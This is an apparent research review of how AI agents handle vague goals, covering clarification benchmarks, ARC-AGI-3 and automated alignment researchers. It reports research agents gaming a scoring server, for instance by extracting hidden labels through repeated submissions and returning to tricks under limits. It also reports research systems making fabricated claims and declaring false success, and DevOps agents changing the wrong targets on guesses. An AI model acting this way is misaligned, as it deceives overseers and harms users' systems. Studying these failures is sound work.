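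AM-Bench also measures task completion separately from compliance with constraints. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, although some of those agents had sensibly stopped to ask and received no reply. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. The agents did the job but broke a rule that the instruction had stated badly or left out, which a user who looked only at the finished work could easily miss.

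### Acting on a guess

Such mistakes do the most damage in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, where one command can affect a live service. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench to measure them. It has 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the instruction states the intention, how precisely it identifies the target and how far a mistake could spread. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run.

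The experiment covered five combinations of model and scaffold, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among runs in which it acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%.

Making the target unclear hurt performance most. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe and successful. This fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Making the intention vague had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

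Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain. As the intention became vaguer, they asked more questions at first, then fewer at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent with several possible targets can list them and ask which one the user means, but a very vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. If that is right, asking will help agents least with the broadest objectives.

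How often a model asks can also depend on the scaffold. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but in 10.5% of runs in the open-source OpenCode scaffold, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both scaffolds it ran in, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked.

### When a question is still worth asking

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PwC measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They prevented agents from asking questions on 84 LHAW variants, then supplied the missing information at fixed points, as if the user had just remembered it. They set each point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions.

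The reasoning behind the experiment is that an agent commits itself as it works. If *V*(0) is the value of the information at the start and *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depend on it, the value at time *t* is at most

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so correcting the goal late should help little. Fewer actions depend on any one input, such as a file, and the agent may find the right file by itself. The success rates on MCP-Atlas fit this pattern, at least for goals.

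| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. The agent therefore had to learn the goal almost at the start. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but the evidence is weak. Receiving it 30% or 50% of the way through gained 3 points over never receiving it, or about one case in 28.

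The formula also assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is too strict for code. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the researchers' general statement that clarification after the midpoint is worse than no clarification.

In 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, questions about the goal are far too late by then. The delay may not have hurt these agents much, because even early information about the goal made no measurable difference on TheAgentCompany.

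### Newer models

The strongest models are now much better at getting requirements out of a client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to start, then builds the software without further contact. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers roughly five questions about what the client wants.

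GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60, though the margins of error overlap. Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements. On average, it misunderstood the equivalent of more than half a requirement per task, and misunderstanding one can be enough to fail the task. Across nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, but a generally better model would probably do better at both.

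In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, when requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69.2% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest came later. The agents in SWE-Clar, however, had to get everything in advance. Their instructions also told them to ask about critical details, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would have thought to ask on their own.

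*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether a model can notice a gap separately from whether it can work once the gap is filled. The benchmark consists of research ideas that lack a detail a programmer would need. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol, working without help, turned 14% of them into specifications ready for coding. When the researchers identified the gap and supplied the detail, it did so for 98%, and the share of resulting programs that passed all their tests rose from 45% to 85%. For this model, most of the difficulty was in finding or filling the gap.

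### Asking, assuming and handing the work back

A question is worth asking when guessing would do more harm, on average, than interrupting. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of guessing the format a client wants, and a wrong guess wastes an hour. Guessing therefore wastes 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the question would take the client five minutes. If the agent is 95% sure, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so it should carry on without asking. If it could find the answer in last month's report in one minute, it should look there first. The calculation changes when a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting a live database, and the agents in UnderSpecBench barely took this into account.

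An agent can show competence by asking questions that only the person can answer. An agent raising money for charity may reasonably ask whether pledges count, or whether there are companies it must not approach. If it also asks which companies to write to first, and then what to do when they don't reply, the answers might help it raise more money, but the person would be choosing the subgoals as well as the overall direction.

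A success rate can't distinguish an agent that plans for itself from one that gets its plan from the simulated user, unless that user doesn't supply plans. The simulated user in LHAW meets this condition because it answers only questions about the removed details. The client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements and answers broad questions, so an agent can get much of its specification by asking.

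Developers could train agents to ask better questions, but current methods depend on a known answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. That reward can't be calculated for a request like "Make the garden nicer", which has no correct answer.

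The experiments all isolate the effect of vagueness well, but they mainly measure whether an agent can recover a specification that somebody else has already written. An agent that colours the header cells navy fails if the specification names another colour, even if the spreadsheet's owner would have been just as happy with navy. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid readings. They also discarded variants that they counted as new tasks, including cases where agents took an incomplete instruction, settled on a sensible reading and finished the job. A person with an open-ended objective often wants an agent to do exactly that.

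Deleting the information usually leaves most of the plan intact as well. The payroll agent still knows which two files to combine and what the result should look like. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to testing the plan itself. It takes a validated plan for each repair and measures how much of it coding agents work out before they write code. Averaged over six models, agents in the Claude Code scaffold covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and how to check the result. An agent with a different but equally good plan would score lower on this measure. The low coverage of checking is still a concern, because an agent that hasn't decided how to test its work is less likely to notice that it guessed wrong.

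## Experiments in which the agent must discover the goal or the order of steps

When researchers delete part of an instruction, the agent can often recover it by asking the user or searching the files. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with hidden goals mentioned earlier, it can do neither. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, describes the games in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

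### How the games work

ARC Prize built 135 games and keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has already learned.

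The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) includes the official prompt, which is five short sentences long. The agent learns from this prompt that it is playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to send an action. After that, its only evidence of success is moving to the next level.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, also without instructions. Ten people attempted each game once, and it kept a game only if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

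The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, compared with people. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* is the agent's number, the score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. Suppose people need 10 actions. An agent that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes agents that try everything until something works. In official runs, ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human number, when completing the level would earn only about 4%.

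Later levels count more toward the score. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score just under 7%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize used coding agents to look for patterns in 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, then checked the findings by hand.

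The models often identified what an action did but not what it was for. By its sixth move in one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never formed the subgoal of rotating and dipping the container to reproduce the pattern in the corner of the screen.

In another game, an early success misled Opus 4.7. It finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, but the level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. By then the agent had turned its mistaken belief into a rule that clicking each target would fill it, and it never recovered. When a success signal arrives only at the end of a level, an agent can't tell from it which of its ideas led to the success.

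GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In a game based on reflection, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering other explanations, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and never built a plan on the right one. An agent that has to reprioritize can make either mistake, sticking with a bad idea or failing to commit to a good one. The comparison between the two models is slightly uneven because GPT-5.5's explanations come from a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

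Scores rose quickly from July. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with Faisal's (2026) figures in *ARC Prize 2026* for the latest models in the standard scaffold. The last column shows scores in a second scaffold, the provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
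| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Both figures are from a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games. It now finds that frontier models, once they understand a game, generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

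Smaller and cheaper models still score lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, although both did well on ARC Prize's older puzzles, which give the solver worked examples.

### Planning depends on memory

The two scaffolds give Astra the same games and actions. In the standard one, the agent's written replies carry over to the next turn, but its private reasoning does not. An agent that has planned ten moves must either write the plan down or work it out again before the next move.

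OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed how much an agent's score can depend on keeping its earlier reasoning and observations. The standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and dropped the oldest messages once the transcript passed 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its early observations. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

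Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort point to the same conclusion. In the standard scaffold, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and was mostly higher when the model reasoned more before each move. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning effort. Much of the effort in the standard scaffold probably went into rebuilding a plan the agent had already made. In that scaffold, however, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort, possibly because without private reasoning it puts more of its thinking into the reply, which the scaffold does carry forward.

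According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard scaffold when OpenAI published its results, arguing that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair. That is reasonable, but the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter allows a better comparison with people. The standard scaffold tests the narrower ability to recognize what will be needed later and write it down. Agents that work for months face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

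Memory explains only part of the rise in scores. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, on public games that ARC Prize made easier than the private ones. Less than two months later, Astra scored 99.9% on private games. Even without preserved reasoning, the best score in the standard scaffold rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The models became much better at working out what a game requires, and most of the low scores in the spring were probably due to a lack of that skill.

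### When the scaffold supplies the method

People can also raise the score by telling the agent how to investigate. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scaffold that requires the model to decide which parts of the picture are objects, write the rules of the game as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened, and plan its moves inside the program. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. In August, NVIDIA (2026) placed Claude Opus 5 in a fuller scaffold called AVO and reached 100% on the public games. The same model had scored 30% in the official test.

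ARC Prize doesn't count results from such scaffolds on its official leaderboard, because they partly measure the intelligence of the scaffold's designers. The gains can also transfer poorly. ARC Prize reports in its paper that a scaffold from Duke University, whose designers had seen three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

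Still, a good method can make up for a large gap in raw ability. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, using a compressed open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agents tested their theories in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. A file of rejected theories should help with GPT-5.5's tendency to reopen old questions. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

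### The subgoals in Astra's notes

The standard scaffold has no method of this kind built in, so Astra's notes there are better evidence of its own planning. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one with adjustable arms, its notes include the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. This line is a plan made of subgoals, and no person had named the parts or pointed out that their lengths mattered. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflection, according to The Decoder.

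ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one that added the rules of combat, then one that modelled the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what appeared on the board.

Writing a route-finder doesn't move the player, so an agent that writes one has chosen a subgoal that serves the goal only indirectly. The prediction checker may be the most useful of the four programs, because an agent that tests its theory against every move could notice that clicking doesn't teleport anything, even if acting on the mistaken belief that it does happens to win the level. However, ARC Prize chose these examples to illustrate Astra's play and doesn't report how often the agent's tools were wrong or useless.

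### A hidden goal is still somebody else's goal

Strong agents can now infer an unstated goal in an unfamiliar environment. This removes one argument sceptics might have used in March, when ARC Prize could still present the task as one that people did easily and AI hardly managed.

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the skills its games test, but "goal inference" would be more accurate, because a designer has already decided what counts as winning. As with METR's tasks, the agent never has to choose between worthwhile aims or judge when to stop. In the terms of the charity example, the games test interpretation, decomposition and some reprioritization, but barely test direction choice. They also don't show what agents do when they have no aim, which was the subject of an MIT island study in October 2026.

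The foundation acknowledges these limits. It describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Determinism helps the agent because one careful test can show what an action will always do in the same situation. By contrast, a fundraiser whose first email gets no reply has learned very little, because the same email might work on someone else or a week later.

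Marcus (2026) called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the same day as ARC Prize's analysis, and welcomed the symbolic models in Astra's notes, having argued for years that AI needed them. But Marcus thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether that forecast or a more optimistic one is right. ARC Prize is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas instead of discovering existing rules.

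### Keys that open nothing

An agent that knows the goal can still choose the wrong subgoals. In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the agent a complete text map of a small maze and told it in the prompt that a key opens a door. The agent had to reach a marked square one step at a time.

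In the first version, a locked door blocked the way, so fetching the key was a necessary subgoal. The agent succeeded in all 100 runs, and nearly 99% of its moves were on a shortest route. The second version had no door, but the key was still in the same place. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75% were towards the key.

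A third version had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would collect it in about half. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. With about 100 runs of each, the difference in success rate could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for how often the agent collected the key.

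Keys usually matter in games and stories, so it is reasonable for a language model to associate them with progress. An agent can use this kind of knowledge to list sensible subgoals for a fundraiser, but the same knowledge can also lead it to propose subgoals that are typical of the situation but pointless in the particular case. The agent has to check whether each subgoal serves the objective, which GPT-OSS-20B usually, but not always, did.

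### The cold mug

The opposite mistake is to skip a necessary subgoal. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (November 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied this mistake in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In some tasks, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, the agent can complete the two subgoals in any order. Other tasks have a fixed order. To put a heated mug on a side table, the agent has to heat the mug before placing it.

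The researchers tested six decision models, which pick from a list of possible actions and give each a probability, without writing out any reasoning. Three of them, JEV, Decider v1.2 and GPT Decisions, were products built for this purpose. The other three were general language models with reasoning turned off. The last column shows the rates for the cleaning, heating and cooling tasks pooled together.

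| Model | Success when order doesn't matter | Success when order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering in text | 79.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering by label probabilities | 75.0% | 17.6% |
| JEV | 70.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5% | 8.8% |

In many failures, the agent was standing at the table with a cold mug and put it down without heating it. To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 such moments and asked each model for its next action twice, once with the full objective and once with only "heat a mug". Given the full objective, JEV put 63.8% of its probability on placing the mug and 14.6% on actions towards heating it. Given only "heat a mug", it put 77.6% on actions towards heating. The other five models shifted in the same direction. The models could identify the necessary step, but they turned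 away from it when the objective also included an easier subgoal that they could finish immediately.

A general reminder to consider dependencies hardly helped, changing success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 points. Adding a worked example about a mug helped some models more. For example, it raised GPT Decisions from 20.8% to 32.1%, but it lowered Decider v1.2 from 89.7% to 85.3%.

The maze with the locked door also has a fixed order, and GPT-OSS-20B never failed there. Unlike the decision models, it could reason before each move, so the decision models' results may not apply to agents that think before acting. The tasks also differ, because the agent can't get through a locked door without the key, but it can put down a mug that is still cold. Ordinary work usually lets an agent do steps out of order, as the mug task does. For example, an agent raising money can email its appeals before the donation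 page works.

The decision models were better at recognizing the necessary step afterwards. When JEV judged whether the first action towards heating, cleaning or cooling had helped, its average score was 0.41 if it saw only the events up to that action, and 0.59 if it saw the whole attempt. Liu and colleagues used JEV's hindsight judgments to train a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. This model succeeded on 82.9% of all the household tasks, compared with 72.8% when training rewarded only the final result. On the tasks with a fixed order, it succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 14.7% for JEV itself. The gain depended on JEV judging each step by its contribution. When JEV instead judged after each action whether the whole task would succeed, the small model reached only 69.3% overall, slightly worse than without JEV's judgments.

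## Research agents given a broad question

The designer of a game knows how to win it, but nobody knows in advance which method will solve a research problem, or whether any will. People can still narrow the task before the agent starts by giving it a question and a way to score its answers, a question alone, or only a field in which to look for one.

The most informative experiment on who should break such work down gave its agents both a question and a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

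### The score

In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The teacher, a model with half a billion parameters, labels the training examples, many of them incorrectly. The student is a newer model about eight times as large. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, so the agents had to find a way to train the student as well as possible using the teacher's flawed labels.

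The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*method* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*)

Here *weak* is the teacher's accuracy, *ceiling* is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *method* is its accuracy after training with the method under test. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75.

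Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The difference reflects effort and freedom as well as skill, because the agents worked far more hours than two people could in a week and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning known ones.

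Each agent had its own workspace, and the team shared a forum for findings and a store of code. Agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The scaffold didn't prescribe an order of work, so the agents chose their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and decided when to drop an idea. But the researchers had already made some large choices. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the study, they deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which made it unusually suitable for automation. They also chose models small enough to train in under two hours and supplied working code for the older methods.

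### How much to decide for the agents

Wen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the planning between people and agents, but ran only one of these comparisons at full scale. The others come from development notes, which describe consistent patterns over many runs but give no scores.

| Choice | What worked better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A different vague direction for each agent, or no directions | Vague directions | Full experiment, one team of nine agents on each side |
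| A fixed workflow, or none | No workflow | Development notes |
| Vague directions, or specific ideas written in advance | Vague directions | Development notes |

The directions were very loose. The researchers suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another consider giving some training examples more weight. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The team without them still achieved almost triple the human researchers' PGR, so the agents didn't need directions to make progress. Because agents on the same team read one another's findings, this is closer to a comparison of two cases than of eighteen.

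The fixed workflow told the agents to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a brief test, train in full, analyse the result and repeat. This led agents to start full training even when an idea depended on an unchecked assumption. Without the workflow, they designed a small experiment to check the assumption first and trained in full only if it held.

For the third comparison, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the work began. Progress was much worse. Most of the ideas belonged to a few popular directions, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents committed to such a list wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

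Wen and colleagues also argue against having a simple program choose the next idea by keeping and varying whichever ones score well. Choosing well depends on knowing why earlier ideas failed, which a score alone doesn't show. For example, a promising method may score badly because one setting makes the training unstable. A program that has only the score may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and rerun the method.

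### Nine agents with one idea

Without directions, the agents soon gathered around a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this loss of diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents each work on a different family, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work on one family and two on another, it is 0.76 bits, and if all nine work on the same one, it is zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 9 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

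Each agent may have good reason to choose the popular approach, but the team can do worse if they all choose it. Suppose one direction has a 30% chance of working and eight others have a 20% chance each, independently, and that one agent can find out whether a direction works. If all nine agents choose the best direction, the team succeeds 30% of the time. If each takes a different direction, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁸, or about 88%. Nine copies of one model with the same information will tend to agree on the best direction, so they need a reason to choose differently, and a vague instruction from a person is enough to give them one.

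Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) asked six models to propose experiments based on recent papers, each working once as a single agent and once as a team. One paper contained an argument for why its method was correct. The four larger models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all listed the same check of that argument first, whether working as a single agent or as a team.

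### Better scores without better methods

Some of the weak-to-strong agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether programs worked, an agent ran the programs to find out. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing the answer to one test question, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR rose.

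Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks.

The legitimate methods transferred unevenly. On new datasets, the best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. A second method reached 0.75 for mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers then tested a method with an original PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too simple, and they tried only one idea at this scale. They also acknowledge that the agents'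 ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which they were discovered. The agents had optimized the score they could see, which did not reward methods for working on other models or data.

### Starting from a human idea

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an August 2026 follow-up, tested human guidance in many more runs. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. One was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero.

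The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They started 30 runs with one human idea each and another 30 without any. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

A smaller experiment measured diversity in work on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Seven teams of five agents received no human idea, seven received one idea for the whole team, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety than those with one, at 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3. The teams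 given no idea had the highest average final score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The agents received a different kind of help in August, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with April's. In April, each agent received a vague direction and had to work out its own idea, while in August it received a detailed proposal, more like the ready-made ideas that had worked badly during development. The August teams also needed less help, because each began with a survey of published methods, written by four other agents. Some of the behaviours already had a strong published remedy. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

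The August comparison included far more runs, so it is the better evidence that a capable agent can do without an expert's specific idea. It doesn't show that variety is useless when the literature offers no good starting point. Chen and colleagues also note that they weren't testing whether human ideas help in general, since both groups of agents could read the same papers.

People supplied direction in other ways too. The briefing listed the benchmarks that counted, the untrained model's score on each, and a one-line hint for improving it. One hint in the briefing on hallucination was to answer using only what the source passage states. The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. A team working on resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents had only one benchmark to optimize. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0%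 on two others, so it had hardly reduced the underlying weakness.

The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers each wrote a proposal without seeing any scores, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic gives deception as an example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average. However, Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

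Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. A monitor had to approve each method's code before training, and the agents never saw the test questions, so they had fewer ways to cheat than in April.

The researchers also widened the search without supplying ideas, by letting agents train a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. The winning method scored higher on sycophancy than the one from the unrestricted search and about as well on power seeking. In a separate test with simulated conversations, it was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

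### Without a reliable score

Systems that handle the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper, have to judge their own work at each stage. Before that, they have to be able to carry out an idea, which many agents struggled to do in mid-2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 tasks from a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each task gave the agent one record-holder's code and asked it to reproduce the next improvement. Some agents received no hint, while others received hints such as pseudocode or a description like one in a research paper. Agents struggled even with detailed hints, so choosing the right direction wouldn't have been enough.

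Agents have since largely overcome that barrier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline in the same competition. The competition measures training speed at a given quality, so the result still shows skill at a measurable task.

The best-known complete systems are the AI Scientist line from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In 2025, the second version wrote three papers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another developer, Intology, says a leading language-processing conference accepted a paper produced by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

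Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that the conference would reject about half of its accepted papers if it repeated the review. A developer can also produce and submit many papers at low cost and report only the successes. Automated reviewers don't solve the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, notes that people found fabricated or unsupported claims in autonomous systems' papers that had passed automated review.

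*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with six agents, each responsible for a stage of the work. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra found that the agents fell back on defaults from their training data, declared success despite obvious failures and showed weak judgment in designing experiments. Dividing the work into stages may have contributed to these problems, given what Wen and colleagues later observed about fixed workflows.

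The CRUX experiment of August 2026, whose rejected papers came up earlier, used a newer model and a looser scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a six-point scale.

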